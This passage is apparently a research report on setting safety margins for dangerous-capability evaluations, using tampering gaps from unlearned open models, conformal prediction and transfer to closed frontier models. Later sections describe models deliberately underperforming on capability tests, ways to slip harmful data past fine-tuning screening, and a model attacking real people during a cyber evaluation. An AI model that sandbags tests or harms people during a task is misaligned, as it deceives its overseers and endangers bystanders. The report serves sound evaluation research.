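The choice should depend on what the evaluator knows about the new model's training. A developer might confirm, for example, that it never tried to suppress biology knowledge. The model's score is also evidence about its training. Dombrowski and colleagues found that even a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 57% of these questions correctly. If a much larger model scores 45%, its developer has probably suppressed the knowledge or filtered it out of the training data. If the knowledge was filtered out, tampering would recover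 little.

When an evaluator is unsure whether the developer suppressed the knowledge, the average gap can hide the danger. Suppose there is a 20% chance of suppression, and the gap is otherwise zero. The average gap is then about 6 points (0.2 × 29), which puts the model at 51%. An evaluator who relied on that average would not act, because the threshold is 70%. But six of the eight gaps in the table are at least 25 points, enough to take the model to the threshold. The chance that it has reached 70% is therefore roughly 0.2 × 6/8, or 15%. If a missed danger is ten times as bad as a false alarm, precautions are worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, as it is here.

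### The mean or the largest gap

The last column of the table shows how the mean performs on models left out of its calculation. It would have been too small for five of the eight, by up to 12 points. A safety margin should err on the large side, but a mean errs about equally in both directions.

Taking the largest of the other seven gaps covers every version except GradDiff, where it falls 2 points short. The success rate of seven in eight is not evidence for the method, because the version with the largest gap is always missed unless another version ties with it. The size of the miss is informative, and 2 points is small.

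Using the largest gap, 40 points, as the margin gives the new model an adjusted score of 85%. A margin this large produces more false alarms. It would have put TAR at 69%, though tampering raised its score only to 36%.

These margins cover only what tampering recovered from the Llama models. The password-locking experiments suggest an extra fifth of the gain, which would add about 6 points to the mean or 8 to the largest gap.

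### How many models a margin needs

Evaluators can calculate how often the largest measured gap should be big enough to cover a new model's gap. The reasoning comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique for putting error bounds on predictions without assuming a particular distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that the technique requires exchangeable data. For tampering gaps, this means that every ordering of the models, including the new one, is equally likely, so nothing distinguishes the new model in advance.

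If an evaluator has n gaps and the new model makes n + 1, the new gap is as likely as any other to be the largest. The chance that it exceeds all the rest is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), which gives

P(new gap ≤ largest of n gaps) ≥ n/(n + 1).

With eight models, the probability that the largest measured gap would be a big enough margin is 8/9, or 89%. A probability of 95% takes 19 models, and 99% takes 99. The second largest of the eight gaps, 38 points, would be enough with a probability of 7/9, or 78%.

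Eight models are too few to set a usable margin at the 95% level. The formula requires a value beyond the largest measured gap, so the margin is infinite and every model would need precautions, whatever its score.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all models, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress, so it can fail for a particular kind of model. Suppose 1 model in 20 has suppressed knowledge and the rest have gaps of zero or less. A margin of zero would then be large enough for 95% of models but too small for every model with suppressed knowledge. Evaluators who care about suppression need enough models with suppressed knowledge to calculate a separate margin for them.

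### Eight versions of one model

The 89% figure does not apply to the Llama results because all eight versions descend from the same base model. Che and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their data points are neither independent nor identically distributed, so they do not run a formal hypothesis test on their correlations.

Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, describe the same problem with schoolchildren. Suppose researchers sample several classrooms and test many pupils in each. Pupils from the same classroom may resemble one another, so testing more of them improves estimates for that classroom but does little to help predict the score of a child in a classroom that wasn't sampled.

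They solve this by giving each group equal weight. With K groups, each gets 1/(K + 1), shared among its members, and the remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to the new group, whose value could be anything. The eight Llama versions make one group, so K is 1, each gap gets a weight of 1/16, and the new group gets the remaining half. The largest gap is then guaranteed to be enough for a model from a new family only 50% of the time.

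More unlearned versions of Llama would not raise that figure. A 95% guarantee would require 19 separately developed model families. TamperBench covers three families, and Dombrowski and colleagues cover two. Even if both studies had measured the right gap, a margin equal to the largest gap would be guaranteed to suffice only 75% of the time with three families and 67% with two. The new model would also have to be exchangeable with the families in the sample, which is doubtful for a closed frontier model.

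A few measurements from the new model family could help set the margin. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey agency that uses a few interviews in a new area to predict the next respondent's answer. The method uses half of those interviews to adjust the prediction to the area and the other half, with data from other areas, to set the error bound. A developer that had measured gaps on several earlier models could use a similar method to predict the next model's gap. However, the method assumes that members of a family are interchangeable, and successive models usually are not, since each tends to have more knowledge than the last.

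Mallick and colleagues also show why the original method is overcautious when there are few groups. With ten groups and a target of 85%, the method has to use the 93.5th percentile of the observed values (0.85 × 11/10) to account for the unobserved group.

### Scores near the top of the scale

If the new model had scored 70%, adding the largest gap would give 110%. One way to avoid this is to work with odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Under representation rerouting (RR), the Llama model scored 28% before tampering and 66% after it. Its odds rose from 0.28/0.72 to 0.66/0.34, or from 0.39 to 1.94, which is a factor of 5. The logarithm of that factor is about 1.61, so the gap is a shift of 1.61 in log-odds:

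ln(0.66/0.34) − ln(0.28/0.72) ≈ 1.61.

A model that scores 70% has odds of 2.33. Multiplying by 5 gives 11.7, which corresponds to a score of 92%. The adjusted score can approach 100% but never pass it.

Log-odds do not account for guessing, so an evaluator may want to correct the scores for guessing first and add the guesses back at the end. Another option is to raise the new model's score by the same share of its distance to 100%. Tampering closed 38 of the 72 points between the RR model's score and 100%, or 53%. The table applies the RR gap to two new models using each method.

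| Scale | Adjusted score, from 45% | Adjusted score, from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 83 | 108 |
| Share of the distance to 100% | 74 | 86 |
| Log-odds | 80 | 92 |
| Log-odds with guesses removed | 93 | 98 |

The model that scored 45% ends up above the 70% threshold on all four scales, so here the scale matters less than the reference group. With a threshold of 85%, only the last scale would trigger precautions. It is also the least stable, because the RR model's starting score was so close to chance. If that score had been 27% or 29% instead of 28%, the shift would have been 3.8 or 3.1 instead of 3.4, and a one-point difference is within the noise of the test.

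The Llama results suggest a different approach. Apart from TAR, whose model could barely write, all the unlearned versions scored between 57% and 71% after tampering, close to the original model's 70%. The methods had suppressed the score by different amounts, so a common end point describes the data better than a common gap. When each of the seven versions is left out in turn, the mean tampered score of the other six predicts its tampered score with an average error of about 3 points, compared with nearly 6 when using their mean gap.

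The difference is much greater for the unmodified Llama, which reached 71% after tampering. The mean end point of the seven versions, 65%, is 6 points below that. Adding their mean gap to the unmodified model's best black-box score of 75% would predict 107%.

If the invented model had the same end point, it would reach 65% and stay below the threshold. But 65% reflects how much biology this Llama model learned. For another model, the evaluator has to estimate the score it would reach without any suppression.

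### Estimating the end point by regression

A regression can make that estimate from facts about the model, such as its size, refusal rate and training method. The eight Llama versions cannot supply the data for this because they are all the same size, they are unlikely to refuse multiple-choice questions, and each unlearning method appears only once, so a method's effect cannot be separated from chance.

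The ten Llama and Qwen models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested vary more. Removing refusals hardly changed their WMDP scores, so a model's size doesn't help predict the gap on this test, though it does predict how much biology the model knows. A straight line through the ten scores rises about 12 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, giving roughly 60% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 71% for 8 billion and 82% for 70 billion.

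The margin is then the predicted score minus the measured one. For a model that scored 45%, it would be 15 points at 1 billion parameters, 26 at 8 billion and 37 at 70 billion. Precautions would apply to the two larger models. This rule reflects the suspicion that a large model with a low score has capability that the test did not elicit, and it gives little or no margin to a model that already achieves the score predicted for its size.

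The line would also have narrowly covered all eight unlearned versions and the unmodified Llama, none of which exceeded 71% after tampering. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because one of the ten points is also a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues say they would need more than two model families to show that even their own trend generalizes. The rule would also set too large a margin for a model whose developer had filtered the subject out of its training data.

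Refusal rate is more useful for tests on which models refuse. Among the ten models, the share of harmful biology requests that a model answered before tampering correlates with its refusal gap at about −0.8. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because the gap is calculated from the score before tampering. The logarithm of model size also correlates with the gap, at about 0.8. The smallest Qwen models also refused least, so ten models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of refusal rate.

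The effect of post-training may differ between model families. In TamperBench, the post-trained version of Qwen3-4B had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 after malicious tampering, compared with 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models scored higher than the base models, most clearly at the smallest size. A regression with a single term for post-training would average these opposite effects and describe neither family well.

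### Published methods for comparison

The published work most similar to this regression is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). They collected results for about 7,000 open-weight models on six public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that estimates the 98th percentile of scores after post-training, given the compute used to train the base model. The curve cannot go above 100%, which avoids the problem with adding points.

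The fitting method penalizes an underestimate 49 times as heavily as an equal overestimate (0.98/0.02). A regulator who considered a missed danger about fifty times as bad as a false alarm would want a similar curve. The gap between a model's measured score and the curve could then serve as that model's safety margin.

Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to older models and tested them on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models that stayed under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the target. In mathematics, too many newer models exceeded the curve because post-training methods had improved, so a margin based on such a curve would need regular updating. Accounting for training computation helped less than one might expect, reducing the average error in coverage from 3.6 points with a flat line to 2.2 points.

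The curves may still be too low for dangerous abilities. They show what developers achieved on ordinary benchmarks, and few of those developers were trying to make a model good at biological weapons or hacking. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model from an unusual family, or one trained with an unusual method, could score above the curve.

Any rule that relies on current scores has a more basic limit. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* that if two models have the same scores but respond differently to training, a prediction from scores alone must be wrong for one of them by at least half the difference between their responses. In the Llama results, the RR and TAR models scored nearly the same under the best prompt attacks (28% and 29%), but tampering raised them to 66% and 36%. A prediction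 based only on those black-box scores would miss at least one of them by about 15 points.

Liu and colleagues get around this limit with four short, standard training runs on copies of the model. They record how each run changes five abilities and use the results to predict the effect of other training. When they held out each of three model families in turn, these predictions had a 39% lower mean squared error than predictions from current scores alone. On a fourth family, Granite, the typical error fell from 1.17 to 0.54 on their standardized scale. On a fifth, GLM, one version of the method consistently predicted the wrong direction of change in science.

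These runs require training access, so an evaluator with only black-box access cannot use them, and an evaluator with training access can usually measure the tampering gap directly. The method might still help a developer choose which of many models to put through a long and expensive tampering test, though Liu and colleagues did not try it on unlearned models.

Black-box evaluators can do more to estimate what better prompting would add. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, break prompts into small pieces that each improve performance, then estimate how many useful pieces their search has missed. They borrow a method that ecologists use to count species. If a search has found f₁ pieces exactly once and f₂ pieces exactly twice, the number still unseen is at least about

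f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)).

If 10 pieces have been found once and 4 have been found twice, the estimate is that 9 are still missing. Many single finds suggest that the search is far from complete. Spangher and colleagues then extend the curve of past improvements to estimate how much the missing pieces would add, with an error of about 5% midway through a search.

This would make the first step of the calibration more rigorous, because an evaluator could check that the search for prompts had gone equally far on every model. But the estimate covers only the kinds of prompts the search can produce, and one unseen piece, such as a password that unlocks a hidden ability, might have an unusually large effect. Spangher and colleagues tried to model such extreme cases and could not get a usable fit.

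Estimating the largest tampering gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, would require results from a large number of separately developed models, and the Llama study covers only one. Researchers have applied the theory to rare harmful answers from a single model, where they could generate as many queries as they needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a test on 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests, in which estimates from 30% of them reliably predicted how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), forecasts of the worst result among 10,000 queries had an average log error of 2.15 when based on 100 test queries and 1.29 when based on 1,000.

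## Whether gaps measured on open models apply to closed frontier models

Anyone who applies a margin calculated from the Llama results to a closed model assumes that it would respond to tampering much as an open model does. An outside evaluator can't check this without deeper access to the closed model, so they have to judge the assumption by what the two kinds of model have in common.

### The case for transfer

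Developers build open and closed models in broadly similar ways, by training a large network to predict text and then improving it with reinforcement learning and other post-training. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in the same way whether or not the public can download them. An experiment cited by Che and colleagues provides some direct evidence. Fine-tuning on as few as ten examples removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune.

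In the Llama experiments, different attacks also tended to succeed on the same models. This suggests that a model's resistance to elicitation is fairly stable across attacks, so an evaluator could estimate it from a few of them. The results don't show how resistant an untested model is.

Open-weight models are also not far behind the frontier. The researcher Sebastian Raschka measures the lag between each open model's release and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a fixed index. According to HeadTopics, his December 2026 analysis found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind, and most major open models were two to six months behind at release.

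Other measurements give longer lags. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The Decoder reports that AISI has put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The longer figure may be more relevant here, because evaluators often keep dangerous-capability tests private. Raschka's comparison also leaves out closed models that have not yet been released, which are the ones for which developers most need a margin.

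The lag also varies between abilities. At launch, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53, as the programmer Simon Willison noted. But on ExploitBench it scored 74.7%, compared with 83% for Fable 5.1 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, according to results relayed by the Chinese news site ITHome.

Open models seem to follow closed ones on hacking tasks, but that doesn't show that their tampering gaps are similar. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long cyber operations. Closed models improved first, and Irregular describes Kimi K3 as following the same path. A short lag is evidence that two models have similar scores, but models with similar scores can have very different tampering gaps, as two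 of the unlearned Llama models did.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a calibration case

K3.1 Pro looks like a good model for measuring a gap, because Moonshot deliberately limited its hacking ability and then published the weights. The company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on an internal test of exploiting real software flaws, while a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%.

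The weights have been public since November 4. Metro Libre reports that the licence allows fine-tuning, but by early December 2026 nobody seemed to have published an attempt to restore the ability.

Such an attempt would be hard to interpret on Moonshot's test, which is probably very small. The published scores are 90.5% for the uncut version, 81% for the released one, 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, 57.1% for GLM-5.3 and 33.3% for Kimi K3. All five are multiples of 1/21, to within rounding, which suggests that the test has 21 tasks. If so, the uncut version solved 19 and the released one 17. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, and recovering one of them would count as restoring half of the lost ability. Moonshot hasn't released the uncut version, so outsiders can't compare the two on a larger test.

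The lost ability may also be missing rather than hidden. Removing training data is closer to the method in *Deep Ignorance* than to unlearning, so a gain from fine-tuning on hacking exercises could be new learning. However, K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If the removed material was in K3's original training data, some of the knowledge could still be in the weights. An evaluator could look for it by fine-tuning on unrelated text first.

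Moonshot's further training raised the score from 33.3% for K3 to 81% for K3.1 Pro, or by ten tasks if the test has 21. This gain is much larger than the loss from the cuts. OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for hacking raised its score only slightly. Further training can evidently add anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 50 points, depending on the model, the test and the budget. Moonshot also changed part of the architecture and used far more computation than most attackers could afford, so a safety margin as large as its gain would be too large for most purposes.

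Better calibration cases may follow. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. Such a case would be useful for setting margins only if the developer released the weights of the reduced model and published scores for both versions on a test with a few hundred tasks.

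### One small model

The best-controlled measurements of suppressed knowledge come from versions of a single Llama model with 8 billion parameters. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, 350 times as many. Tampering has worked on every model family and size that researchers have tried, including 21 models in *TamperBench* and models of up to 405 billion parameters in the Safety Gap Toolkit, which is good evidence that it works on other models. But those studies mainly measured the removal of refusals, so they are poor evidence of how many points tampering would recover from a large model with suppressed knowledge.

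Developers could supply the missing data, but in 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run comprehensive tests of their open models with the safeguards removed. Outsiders would need a lot of hardware to test the largest models. K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. The Safety Gap Toolkit can fine-tune models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one server with eight H100 chips, but it can't split a larger model across several servers. Even with LoRA, the whole model has to fit in memory.

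Repeating the whole Llama study at this size, with 65 models and 11 attacks, would be very expensive, but a government institute should be able to apply one unlearning method and two or three attacks to one large open model. Even one such result would be more useful for setting frontier margins than many more results from 8-billion-parameter models.

Refusal gaps tend to widen in larger models, and an evaluator can at least extrapolate that trend. This isn't possible for an ability that small models lack altogether, and deliberate underperformance may be one. On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows the right answers and avoids them should score below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested for this in small models told to do badly, and found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. If larger models can hide their knowledge more selectively,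 gaps measured on small ones will leave out some of what a frontier model could hide.

### Different post-training

Closed models also go through post-training that outsiders know little about. In *TamperBench*, post-training had opposite effects on the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, so there is little reason to expect a third developer's methods to match either. Developers of closed models can test helpful-only versions, so they have no refusal gap to estimate.

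A helpful-only version removes refusals, so the evaluator mainly needs to know whether the developer suppressed the subject, filtered it out of the training data or left it alone. The developer could tell the evaluator this in confidence. If it left biology alone, the results for the unmodified Llama suggest a margin close to zero. If it used unlearning, a margin of 30 or 40 points is more realistic. A truthful account of the training would therefore improve the estimate more than data from additional open models would, but it would not help with abilities that post-training had hidden by accident.

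Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could make open models misleading in the opposite direction. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder. Because a distilled model learns from what the closed model displayed, it could nearly match the closed model's ordinary scores without acquiring abilities that the closed model has but rarely shows. Its tampering gap would then be too small to use as a margin for the closed model. This is a conjecture, but evaluators could test it by comparing the gaps of distilled and undistilled open models.

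### Models that suspect a test

Frontier models increasingly recognize evaluations. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This is not evidence that the model's capability scores were too low, because alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave rather than what it can do.

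Researchers have shown that models can lower such scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models did worse on capability tests after being told that high scores would restrict their deployment. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used prompts chosen to heighten models' awareness of being tested, and the models underperformed more. On coding tasks, however, models stated in their reasoning that they intended to do badly but still wrote correct programs. The paper suggests that having to write valid, working code makes it harder to act on the intention. If that holds for stronger models, hacking tests may be less affected by deliberate underperformance than question-and-answer tests in biology.

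Evidence from ordinary testing is weaker. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, and its results on some biology tests fell slightly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging but doesn't show that it caused the fall. But GPT-6.2 Astra also broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

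Suspecting a test can even make a model more willing to use its abilities. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in simulations, which Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In these simulations, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them.

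These results show that models can underperform when someone prompts or trains them to, but not that a frontier model scores lower on capability tests merely because it suspects it is being tested. If one did, a tampering gap measured on open models that were trying their best would not account for the difference, no matter how many such models the evaluator measured. Fine-tuning the closed model on correct answers would be a much better check.

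### Long agent tasks

Most of the suppression gaps come from multiple-choice questions, while the most worrying cyber tests require long chains of actions. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance p of succeeding at each, and one failure ends the attempt. Its overall chance of success is then p³². The table shows how this changes when tampering adds three percentage points to p.

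| Success per step, before → after | Success on the whole attack, before → after |
|---|---|
| 80% → 83% | 0.1% → 0.3% |
| 90% → 93% | 3% → 10% |
| 95% → 98% | 19% → 52% |

The same small improvement adds almost nothing to a weak model's score but 33 points to a strong model's. These numbers are only illustrative because real agents can retry failed steps, but results on long tasks do change abruptly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, while both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Adding a fixed number of points to Sol's score of zero would not have shown how close its successors were.

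It would be better to measure tampering gaps on agent tasks directly, now that open models can complete some of them. Kimi K3's one success in ten on a simulated network suggests that such tests would no longer produce only zeros. Evaluators would learn more by recording how many steps the model completes before and after fine-tuning than by recording only whether it finishes. Until they have such data, a gap measured on WMDP is best applied only to knowledge tests.

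### Matching the margin to the threat

How much of a tampering gap to include in the margin also depends on who might misuse the model. Che and colleagues recommend tampering tests most directly for models with open weights, models that customers can fine-tune and models whose weights might leak. Someone who can only send prompts to a closed model cannot change its weights, so the margin for that person needs to cover better prompts, tools and extra computation. In that case, the tampering gap is useful mainly as a cautious upper limit on the extra capability that prompts can elicit.

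Someone who steals the weights can do everything an open-weight user can, so a margin that covers theft should include the full tampering gap, plus whatever ability the thief could add through further training. A lone criminal might struggle to use the files. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes even when compressed, and according to Tom's Hardware, one common program for running models needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips to serve it. A group that can steal and run such a model probably has the staff and computers to fine-tune it, so evaluators should not assume a weak attacker when setting this margin.

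Fine-tuning services lie in between. The customer supplies examples, and the company trains the model on its own servers and can screen the data first. *TamperBench* notes that attackers can get past screening by mixing a few harmful examples into harmless data or by writing examples that don't trigger the company's filters. The right margin depends on how much ability a customer can recover despite the screening. With the company's permission, an outside evaluator may be able to measure that directly by submitting disguised training data.

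A developer can use separate margins for separate decisions. Suppose a helpful-only model scores 50 and the threshold is 70. The evaluator adds 5 points for prompting, 15 for the fine-tuning service and 30 for stolen weights, which gives adjusted scores of 55, 65 and 80. Only the last crosses the threshold, so the developer should protect the weights better but could keep selling ordinary access and fine-tuning. Using the 30-point margin for every decision would restrict all users because of a danger that comes only from theft, while using the 5-point margin would leave the weights underprotected.

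### Measuring the gap on the closed model

The main alternative to borrowing a margin from open models is to give evaluators a helpful-only version of the closed model or let them fine-tune it. Most objections to transfer then no longer apply, because the evaluator tampers with the model in question, at its actual size and after its own post-training. The evaluator can also choose a test that resembles the danger, including long agent tasks.

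Some evaluators already get part of this access. AISI ran the Astra models on Zero Energy with safeguards disabled, so it had less need to add a margin for refusals. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI still described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" and said that better scaffolding, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve them. METR's 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol included a version without its usual restrictions. Published accounts of these tests don't mention fine-tuning, so they don't provide a measurement of the suppression gap.

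Deeper access creates security risks. A tampered model or its training data could leak, and a capable model can do harm during the test, as Mythos 5's attempted attack showed. A developer could reduce the risk of leaks by keeping the weights on its own servers. The evaluator would choose the training data and settings, and the developer would run the job, test the result and delete the tampered copy. The evaluator would need logs or some other way to confirm that the developer had run the job properly, and both sides would still have to protect the dangerous training data.

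For a frontier model close to a threshold, it seems worth measuring the gap directly by fine-tuning the model itself. A few short fine-tuning runs use little computation compared with the original training, and the Llama gaps alone ranged from 7 to 40 points, so a margin borrowed from open models could easily be wrong by 20 points. Borrowed margins make more sense when the developer refuses access, or as a first check to decide which models need the more demanding fine-tuning test.

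### A back-test

Researchers could largely settle whether gaps measured on open models apply to a closed model by predicting the closed model's gap and then measuring it. They would run the same black-box tests on the closed model and on a set of open ones. Using only the open models' tampering results and agreed facts about the closed model's training, they would publish a predicted gap and a margin. The developer or a trusted evaluator would then fine-tune the closed model with the same methods and compare the measured gap with the prediction. To be worth using, the prediction should beat simple rules such as a margin of zero or the same margin for every model.

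It would be safest to start with older closed models. Open models usually catch up within a year, so letting a trusted team tamper with a year-old closed model would add little danger even if a copy leaked. If the method failed on older models, that would be a strong reason not to use it on today's frontier models, but success would not prove that it works there, because new models may differ from old ones.

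A few successful tests on closed models would not show that a margin is large enough. Suppose a margin is designed to cover 95% of closed models but covers only 80%. It would still pass on five models in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The chance of an unbroken run of passes would fall below 5% only at 14 models (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.04), and the models would have to be independent. No single developer has 14 independent models, so several companies would have to take part. Fewer tests would be informative if they found models whose gaps far exceeded the margin.

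Nobody seems to have published such a test on a closed frontier model. In the closest attempts, Che and colleagues made predictions for unlearning methods left out of the calculation, and Liu and colleagues made predictions for unfamiliar model families, but both teams worked with open models.

Researchers without access to a closed model could start by treating K3.1 Pro as if it were closed. They would predict its gap from smaller open models and publish the prediction before fine-tuning the weights. This would test whether gaps measured on small models apply to one near the frontier, but not whether they apply to models with a closed developer's post-training.
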